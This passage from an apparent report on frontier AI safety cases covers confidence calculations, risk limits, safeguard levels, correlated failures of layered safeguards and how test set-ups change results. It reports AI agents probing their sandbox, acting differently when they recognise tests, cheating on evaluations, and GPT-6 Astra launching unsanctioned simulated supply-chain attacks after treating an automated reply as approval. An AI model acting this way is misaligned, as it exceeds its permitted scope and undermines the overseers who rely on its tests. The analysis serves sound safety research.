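The method suits slow projects with many steps. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open the problem of threats that unfold faster than a developer can respond. Their argument also covers only novices using one route to harm, so it needs a separate claim that nobody else could use the assistant to push the risk above the threshold. They support this claim with expert assessment of the model's test results.

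### Confidence in the top claim

A developer might claim that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is below one in 1,000 a year, but be only 80% sure that its argument for this is sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this kind of confidence in an argument.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the ones below it. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The developer answers these or changes the system, then must assess any remaining doubts and decide whether to accept them. Nobody attaches probabilities to the argument until this is done.

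Barrett and colleagues applied this to an expanded fragment of the cyber safety case from Goemans and colleagues. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims that detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and shutdown at most one. Each smaller claim has its own evidence and an assumption about why that evidence applies, for instance that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one. A further assumption, that no time passes between the steps, brings the total to seven elements.

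They combined the probabilities of these elements in two ways. The product method multiplies them, while the sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each element and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three pieces of evidence, plus values for the assumptions, the product method gave a confidence of 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

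They say both methods assume the elements are independent, but only the product does. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a valid lower bound on the chance that every element holds, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This bound can still be far too pessimistic.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. The claim is only a small part of a safety case, and a case with 50 elements would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about, say, what executives will do under pressure.

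The method can also lower the calculated confidence when an argument improves. For example, splitting one vague step into three careful ones brings two more numbers below 1 into the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but these bring back the subjectivity that the calculation was meant to limit.

### Where the probabilities come from

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts for the elements that required a forecast, so they simulated one with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each instance a role, such as economist or policy analyst, showed it a summary of the others' answers and let it revise its own. The simulated panel's estimates were 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, between 62% and 73% for six other doubts, and only 19% for the possibility that a model schemes to get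 round fine-tuning.

Ten runs of the procedure produced similar figures, so the estimates are reproducible, which was one of the aims. This is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the panel consists of 50 copies of one model, which probably share its mistakes. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Barrett and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

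New kinds of attack are a harder problem, because the developer can't be sure its monitoring will recognise them. Assurance 2.0 then requires a risk assessment of the remaining doubt, so the developer has to estimate the likelihood and severity of something unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest that part of the answer may be to argue that society could withstand such an attack.

Safety engineers are sceptical of these calculations too. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

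Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the results for comparisons, not as absolute values, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In the cyber fragment, for example, settling a doubt about slow detection would raise confidence by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for a doubt about the shutdown procedure. A team short of time could use this difference to decide which doubt to work on first, even if it doesn't believe the overall figure of 0.2.

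For a developer that wants an absolute number, they repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put the probability inside the claim and argue for it explicitly. Clymer and colleagues do roughly this. Reviewers can then dispute particular inputs, such as the number of attempts, but they still have to judge whether the model that combines them is right. In the example safety case, the only evidence that the model's assumptions and parameters are conservative is again expert assessment.

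### Rare harm gives little feedback

Airlines fly many millions of hours a year and investigate what goes wrong, so aviation regulators can check their estimates against experience. AI developers have much less experience to check against. In the case worked by hand, the safeguarded assistant leaves a 0.4% chance of a successful attack each year. If that estimate is correct, the chance of seeing no successful attack in five years is about 98%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 82%. Five years without a successful attack would therefore be very weak evidence about which figure was right.

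Near misses and smaller incidents could inform the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues suggest using them when modelling risk. But much of the estimate would still depend on experts, and it isn't obvious how best to question them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one participant doubts the value of asking them about narrow steps, such as whether a certain attacker could carry out a certain technique with a model of a certain ability. The participant guesses that showing experts the model and asking directly for the annual risk would work better. If so, the detailed formulas mainly make the reasoning visible and may not make the answer more accurate.

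Choosing cautious values doesn't fix bad inputs, because the errors multiply. If a developer plays it safe by setting the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm each three times too high, the estimate is 27 times too high, and the 3 added deaths become 81. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies without good reason.

However, a fixed limit gives a company a commercial reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues point out. If the limit is five deaths and the company's estimate is six, it could reconsider several inputs, and a reviewer would struggle to prove that any single change was unreasonable.

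### The judgements behind a level

Defenders of direct estimation can reply that levels depend on the same guesses. Suppose a developer sets its target at level 3, the skilled individual. It has implicitly decided that level 4 teams are rare enough, or unlikely enough to use this model, for the remaining risk to be acceptable. To judge that sensibly, it needs to know roughly how many such teams exist, how persistent they are and how much harm they would do. Those are a, f(t) and D for a different group of attackers. The label "3" doesn't record these estimates, so nobody can tell from it whether one is wrong by a factor of ten.

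This reply holds for the target but less well for the achieved level. The finding that it takes 60 days to get past the safeguards doesn't depend on how many people want to try. If an intelligence agency discovers ten times as many attackers as everyone thought, the risk estimate rises tenfold, but the finding stands and only the target needs revision. A level scheme keeps the measured part separate from the guessed part, while a single risk figure such as "3 deaths a year" combines them, so a reader can't tell which part was weak.

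In some industries, standards can specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. An engineer who follows such a standard relies on an estimate that others have made and debated. When Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025, frontier AI had no equivalent, so a developer that chose a level had to work out for itself how that level related to risk.

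### A risk estimate still needs a limit

An estimate of three added deaths a year is not enough to decide whether to release a system until someone sets how many are acceptable. That choice matters at least as much as the modelling. The assistant in the hand calculation adds a three-in-1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. This is within a limit of five expected deaths a year, but it is 30,000 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which allows a one-in-ten-million chance per year of such an event.

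Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, because setting them requires weighing harm against benefit, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty. Companies have a stake in all three judgments. The same limit could apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons if it used one unit for both, such as expected deaths. Measuring both risks in that unit would show whether a company was spending its safety budget in the right place.

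The limit therefore serves as a target level, and the estimate for the live system serves as an achieved level. The developer could also calculate a potential level by rerunning the model with the evasion times that a red team measured against a stricter filter. As with levels, each estimate must use evasion times measured on the configuration it describes.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will follow. Anthropic's later trouble with ambiguous capability thresholds somewhat weakens this advice. Koessler and colleagues also support using a risk estimate as one consideration among several, which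 still seems reasonable.

A developer could make its estimate more useful by also publishing a break-even point, the number of attempts a year at which the risk reaches the limit. In the hand calculation, each attempt adds 0.03 expected deaths, so the system stays within a limit of five expected deaths a year if no more than 166 people a year make an attempt. The developer is poorly placed to know whether the number will stay that low, but a government with better information about attackers could check this without repeating any of the red-teaming.

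## Whether safeguard levels can be ranked and combined

Safeguard levels form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the size of the gaps between levels, so a rating of 4 doesn't mean that a system is twice as well protected as one rated 2. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal. The runner in second place beat the runner in fourth, but their places don't show by how many seconds. Similarly, a level 4 attacker in IEC 62443 has more resources and motivation than a level 2 attacker, but the standards don't quantify the difference.

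Only the order of the numbers matters on an ordinal scale, so a sound conclusion should still hold if the levels are renumbered in the same order. Suppose one system has levels 1 and 4 for two kinds of protection, and another has 3 and 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second system looks better. But if the top level were labelled 10 instead of 4, the first system's average would be 5.5 and it would look better, although neither system has changed. Comparing the systems on one kind of protection at a time gives the same result under both labellings, as does comparing their lowest levels, 1 and 3.

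Some people take this as a reason to replace levels with quantitative estimates of risk, and others as a reason to keep the levels but stop doing arithmetic with them. The same choice arose in IEC 62443, which had to specify how an owner should get from a risk to a target level.

### Braband's objection to the arithmetic

In the sample formula from the 2015 draft of Part 3-2, the analyst scored a threat's likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiplied the two scores to get a risk R. The draft treated a risk of 4 as tolerable and set the target level at

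SL-T = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A risk of 16 gives 3.75, which rounds down to a target of 3. Braband points out that a risk of 17 would give a target of 4, even though both risks are in the draft's highest category. (No threat could actually score 17, since it isn't the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 5. The next possible score is 20.) He also notes that the draft gave no reason for treating 4 as tolerable.

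His main objection is to multiplying the scores. "Minor" gets a 2 because it comes after "trivial", and nobody has shown that minor harm is twice as bad as trivial harm. He asks what B × C would mean if the draft had labelled its categories with letters, and why an analyst should multiply the scores rather than add them.

The formula can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose each step on either scale is a tenfold increase, with likelihood running from once in 10,000 years to once a year and impact from $1,000 to $10 million.

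| Likelihood score | Impact score | Product | Target level | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | $10 |

The first two threats carry the same risk but get different targets. The last two get the same score although one is ten times worse. Braband gives a typical example, with values like those in published standards, in which risks with the same score differ by a factor of almost 1,000. Adding the scores would rank the threats in the table correctly, but only because every step is tenfold. An analyst can't work out which operation to use from the scores alone.

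The formula also produces a single number, but the series requires a vector of seven. It treats a level as an amount of risk reduction, while Part 3-3 defines levels by the type of attacker. The draft doesn't explain how the two are related. Braband calls the approach dangerous because an analyst can follow it without thinking qualitatively about security.

Braband's argument rules out adding, averaging or multiplying levels. It also rules out measuring the size of a shortfall, since a system one level short in two places isn't necessarily as far from its target as a system two levels short in one. Checking that an achieved level is at least the target is still valid, because it uses only the order of the levels. Risk matrices are also still valid, and his own method uses one without multiplying anything.

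The argument also doesn't rule out direct estimates of risk. Clymer and colleagues multiply attempts, probabilities and deaths, which is valid because these are real quantities. Multiplying labels such as "minor" and "unlikely" would be invalid however good the data. Braband is sceptical of direct estimates because he thinks IT security risks are too complex to calculate, and he criticises the draft for "pretending unjustified accuracy". That criticism could also apply to an estimate that changes tenfold when someone revises the number of attackers, but better data would fix that problem.

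### Levels based on failure rates

Safety engineering has levels defined by numbers, such as the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems. Ladkin's mailing-list post *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths* (2016) describes a SIL as a reliability requirement on a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 requires that it fail in fewer than one in 10 of the cases where it has to act. The limit is one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Engineers still can't multiply the labels, but they can calculate with the failure rates.

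| | Safety integrity level | IEC 62443 security level |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One safety function | A zone, conduit or product, for each of seven requirements |
| Defined by | How often the function may fail | The kind of attacker it should stop |
| Number attached | Yes | No |

Security levels lack such numbers because attackers exploit weaknesses deliberately. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, and its failures don't depend on anyone's intent. But an attacker who finds a weakness in a safeguard can exploit it every time and tell others about it. A figure such as "stops 90% of attacks" therefore applies only to particular attackers and can change when the attackers change.

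According to another mailing-list post, *SILs and Security Levels* (Maier, 2016), IEC 61508 refers to a required SIL but doesn't formally define an achieved SIL or a SIL capability. IEC 62443 therefore distinguishes more clearly between what a system needs and what it has, though the meaning of each level is clearer in IEC 61508.

Feakins and colleagues propose an equivalent of SILs for frontier AI. They think Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels could be analogues, and suggest industry standards for each hazard these levels cover. Their model is the car industry, where companies can follow the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels in ISO 26262. Such standards would help if they specified how reliable a safeguard has to be for a given hazard.

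The analogy is loose, though, because a Critical Capability Level describes how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, whereas a SIL describes how reliable a protective function must be. Ladkin warns against similarly confusing SILs with aviation's Design Assurance Levels, which grade how critical a component is. An AI standard would need both scales, plus a rule for how much reliability each degree of danger requires.

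Feakins and colleagues acknowledge "long-standing reservations" about SILs and cite John McDermid's 2001 paper *Software safety: where's the evidence?* McDermid points out that standards prescribe development methods for software at each level, with little evidence that the methods produce software as safe as the level implies. An AI standard could easily have the same problem. If it counted a classifier plus a bug-bounty programme as level 3, developers could comply without anyone knowing how often the combination fails. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

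### What a second safeguard adds

Developers usually rely on several safeguards, so even a good measurement of each one does not show how well they work together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second stops 90% of the attacks that get past the first, so only 1% get through. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

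P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the two 90% safeguards, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops almost half of the attacks that the first one misses. It is probably worth having, but treating the layers as independent in a safety case would understate the number of successful attacks by a factor of more than five.

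Two safeguards' failures can be correlated even if separate teams build them and share nothing, because some attacks may be hard for both to recognise. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard to recognise and the rest are easy. Each safeguard stops every easy attack and independently misses a random half of the hard ones, so each misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks, or 5% of all attacks, then get past both safeguards. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates would give only 1%.

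### Why diversity adds more safety than confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control. Adding a second, independently developed component almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but it is very hard to show by how much. They conclude that such diversity probably raises safety significantly but raises confidence in the safety case much less.

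Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why with a more extreme case. Two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands would both fail at most once in 100 million, if their failures were independent. They call this calculation simplistic because there is no feasible way to confirm independence. To be 95% confident of a failure rate below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a rate below one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million. Multiplying the two rates would avoid nearly all of that testing only if the failures were independent, and checking that would itself take a huge number of tests. They do think tests can support modest confidence in independence or reveal signs that it is absent.

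Layers can also fail together because they share an input. In a self-driving car, a separate safety system might check every action the main system proposes. If both rely on the same picture of the road and that picture omits a pedestrian, the safety system will approve an action that hits the pedestrian. Two classifiers could likewise both fail if they receive the same faulty translation of a user's request.

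Nuclear power stations show how a safety case can use several different systems without assuming that they fail independently. The ordinary control system runs the plant. A limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if that isn't enough. The main safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to a much higher standard. The only claim made for the limitation system is that it makes emergency shutdowns less frequent. If that claim were wrong, the plant would have more shutdowns, which are expensive, but it would still be safe.

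This design is harder to apply to an AI assistant. A drone can have a simple, well-tested device that stops it leaving a permitted area, because the device only has to track the drone's position. A filter against dangerous chemistry advice has to interpret text, which usually requires another AI model. In that case, no layer is strong enough to support the main claim by itself, so the developer has to measure how the layers fail together.

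### Measurements of layered AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

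| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together missed about as many actions as predicted for independent layers, but the two judges together missed almost five times as many as predicted. Yang also expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. Under the stricter way of counting misses, pairs of judges performed like 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and all four judges together performed like 1.65. The rules plus one judge performed like 1.86 to 2.09.

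A natural remedy would be to use judges from different companies. This may help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or architecture. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, which might cancel some of the benefit when a developer picks the best model from each company. Yang found no clear advantage. Pairs that included a judge from another company, with reliable records of which model had answered, were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, compared with between 1.22 and 1.32 for pairs from a single company.

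A safeguard's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but stopped nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the bad actions by itself, but stopped a few that the judges had missed. A developer that chose the safeguard with the best individual score could therefore add one that stops only what its existing safeguards already stop.

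The result for rules and judges is encouraging, but Yang does not claim to have established that they are independent. The planned statistical test of independence failed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a substantial correlation. On a separate set of actions, mostly outside the subjects the rules covered, the rules missed 52.9% of what they should have stopped. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them.

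How a developer counts referrals to a human also matters. One judge passed 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions counted as stopped and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is fair only if a reviewer is available and makes the right decision, so a safety case that uses it needs evidence about the reviewers too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them against attackers who adapted to each safeguard. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a classifier that checks requests and answers, reduced this to 3%. A second reduced it to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. A diagram of the seven layers would not show that nearly all of the protection came from one of them.

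Even that layer's strength depended on the attack. A different automated method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time. Another filter, with its threshold unchanged, blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. These results make it hard to give a safeguard a single failure rate the way an engineer can for a valve.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the correlation between safeguards came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between the six weaker safeguards. Yang's estimates of the same effect ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Both results fit Bloomfield and Rushby's view that some cases are hard for every component, though neither identifies exactly why safeguards fail together.

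Alotaibi and Ahmed's most useful comparison for a safety case was between the performance predicted from component measurements and that of the assembled system. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, more attacks got through than predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The models tested were old and weak, so the percentages probably won't carry over to current products. The finding that component measurements overestimated both safety and usability is more likely to generalise.

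### What a claim about the whole system can say

The invented AI company described earlier had a target vector of (3, 2, 3) for biological misuse, cyber misuse and weight theft, and its original safeguards had a potential vector of (3, 3, 2). Both add up to 8, so someone who compared the totals would conclude that the safeguards could meet the target at their best settings. But the potential level for weight theft was 2, below the target of 3, so a skilled thief could still take the weights. The company can publish the vector instead of the total, so that readers see this shortfall immediately.

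If a company needs a short summary of its safeguard levels, it can report the lowest one. This makes sense when an attacker can choose between several routes to the same harm. If the filter against biological misuse is at level 3 but server security is at level 2, a level 3 attacker can steal the model and run it without the filter. The protection against that harm is therefore level 2. The comparison works only if a level refers to the same kind of attacker on both routes. For unrelated harms, the company should report each level with its target, because a level 2 safeguard is not a weakness if the target is also level 2.

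The rule is different for layers that an attacker has to get past one after another. If any layer can block a request and none interferes with the others, the system stops every attacker that its strongest layer stops. A level 2 filter followed by a level 3 filter therefore gives at least level 3. Two level 2 filters give at least level 2 and might reach level 3, but only a test of both together can show whether they do, and there is no reason to expect level 4.

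Combined safeguards may interfere with one another. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its laser sensor detected her several times after that. But the sensors kept classifying her differently, and the software that combined their results never correctly predicted her path. Testing each sensor separately could have shown that it detected pedestrians, but missed this fault.

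Adding layers also uses up the allowance for wrongful refusals. Suppose a developer allows its safeguards to block up to 5% of harmless requests, and each of two filters blocks 4%. Together they could block 4% to 8%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Each filter might therefore have a potential level of 3 on its own, while the two together exceed the 5% limit at those thresholds.

A developer that wants to claim more protection than its strongest layer provides has to test the complete system, at its live settings, against attackers trying to get past every layer. It can then report both a level and a quantity, for example that skilled individuals made 300 independent attempts on the complete system and none succeeded. Readers can compare this result with the target level, or use the resulting upper limit of about 1% on the success rate to estimate risk from the same kind of attacker.

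## Whether results from testing hold in deployment

A result such as "0 of 300 attempts succeeded" describes the system the testers attacked. Users may get a system with different tools, a different filter threshold or a newer model, so the published result can be too alarming or too reassuring, depending on what the developer was testing.

A model's potential is what it could do for someone who gets the most out of it, so it is a hazard. A safeguard's potential is the protection it could give at its best workable settings, which may be more than it gives in deployment. Testing both "at full strength" is therefore cautious for the model but not for the safeguard.

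| | Stronger in the test than in use | Weaker in the test than in use |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation, when testing a model | Overstates the danger | Understates the danger |
| Settings, when testing a safeguard | Overstates the protection | Understates the protection |

Weak elicitation and testing safeguards at stricter settings than those used in deployment both make a system look safer than it is, and the two errors multiply. As an invented example, suppose a skilled user could complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks with an unprotected model, and the deployed filter misses 10% of them. If the filter misses easy and hard tasks equally often, the user completes 8%. A developer whose testers completed only 40% of the tasks with the unprotected model, and who tested the filter at a setting that misses 1%, would report 0.4%, a twentieth of the true figure.

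Errors in the other direction are safer but can still mislead. If the testers had better tools than any user and switched the filter off, the developer might report 90%. That figure wouldn't lead anyone to release a dangerous system, but it also wouldn't help them decide whether the filter was good enough.

### How far elicitation moves a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses, which are the software that presents the game to the model and returns its moves. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

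With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations so it could reuse earlier work. The two best scores also came from different amounts of reasoning, but that difference explains little of the gap.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
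|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored much better with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the first harness and maximum effort. The stronger set-up was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep both harnesses, since the standard one lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows how a model does with the features its developer built for it. A safety case is about what users could get the model to do, so for a dangerous skill the second kind of test would usually be the better guide. OpenAI's customers can use these features too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning them on for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through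 the interface OpenAI sells to programmers. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

Results from different set-ups are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra's score was almost thirteen times Sol's in that comparison, but about eight times Sol's when both used the standard harness. A safety case that compares a new model with its predecessor could go wrong in the same way.

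Test results also depend on how much computation agents can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens per task. AISI also estimated a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

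A small computation budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most to a safety case. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the test stopped. It also found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a safety margin that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and hacking.

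Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. It trained them on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Even after this, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas.

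This was a sensible test for an open-weight release, because it tried to measure the model's potential and not just how it behaved as released. But the result depends on how good OpenAI's fine-tuning was. If someone later finds a better method, they can apply it to copies that OpenAI can't recall. Goemans and colleagues similarly note that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because the developer can't effectively take the model offline.

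Refusals can make a model look less capable in a test than it is. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's solution, which is to count refusals as successes to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". This errs on the side of safety, but it can make a more cautious model look more dangerous. The post suggests that some of Astra's largest apparent gains in biology may have come from this adjustment. Testing a version without refusal training would avoid the problem, if the developer has one.

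High scores can also be misleading, because a model that cheats may pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Matching the test to the user

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should keep the risk of under-elicitation low, for example by adjusting computation, scaffolding and tools, or by fine-tuning. At a minimum, their testing should match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario. It should also match the context in which they expect the model to be used, including the tools and scaffolding users will have.

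These two requirements can lead to different tests. Suppose a company sells a coding agent to banks and worries about misuse by a novice hacker. The banks' engineers will give the agent better tools than the novice has, so a test using only the novice's tools would understate what the product can do. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights, however, could fine-tune the model, which no bank is likely to do. The cautious choice is to run both tests and use the more worrying result.

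The Code's minimum resembles the condition in the release argument that testers be at least as able as the threat actor in the target.

Goemans and colleagues call the step from a test to the real world "substitution", since it replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a set of test tasks. The step is valid only if the tasks and the test conditions are representative of the real world. Their template states this condition as a separate claim next to the argument, so a reviewer can dispute it without disputing the test results.

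Rules based on how a developer trained a model can't account for how much users later spend running it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of whether a user later spends one dollar or a thousand on a task.

### Models that may recognise a test

Even if a developer matches every tool and setting, the model may behave differently in deployment because it recognises when it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment on this problem, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or secretly breaking a rule. In o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

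However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests, and that part might not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness doesn't fit into the four-case table, because nobody can set it to "stronger" or "weaker" and the direction of the error is uncertain. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer will underestimate the danger. But a model might also attack a simulated company because the company looks fake, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

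Hiding a test from the system being tested is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

The problem may be getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and concludes that future versions will always be aware they are being evaluated unless OpenAI changes course. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but a safety case doesn't have to settle whether it is right. A developer that can't tell how much of a good result is due to evaluation awareness shouldn't count the whole result as evidence about deployment. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6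 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, makes a similar point when it says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Separate filters are probably less likely to behave differently in deployment than in testing. A classifier that only scores text gets few clues about whether the text came from a tester or a customer, and its training is unlikely to have taught it to treat the two differently. Refusal training carries more of this risk because it works through the model itself. A developer that relies mainly on a filter therefore has one less reason to doubt its test results, although it still has to test the settings it uses in deployment.

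### Astra with its classifiers switched off

A test AISI published in September 2026 shows how much can depend on which safeguards are running. In several earlier incidents, AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked real systems outside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether Astra would do the same. Other language models simulated everything the agent interacted with, so its actions had no real effects. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

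According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises a target through software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. After AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

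Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the test, unusually, sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. A human supervisor might have refused. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% figure doesn't show how often the released product would complete such an attack. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but the test didn't measure how well they do so. The rate would fall to about 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 19 out of 20 of the completed attacks, but only to 14.6% if they stopped half. Finding out which is closer would require repeating the test with the classifiers on.

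AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. After reviewing the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI concludes it is "possible" that the model could attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. This conclusion is reasonable, and much weaker than a claim that the behaviour would occur at a rate of 29.2% in deployment.

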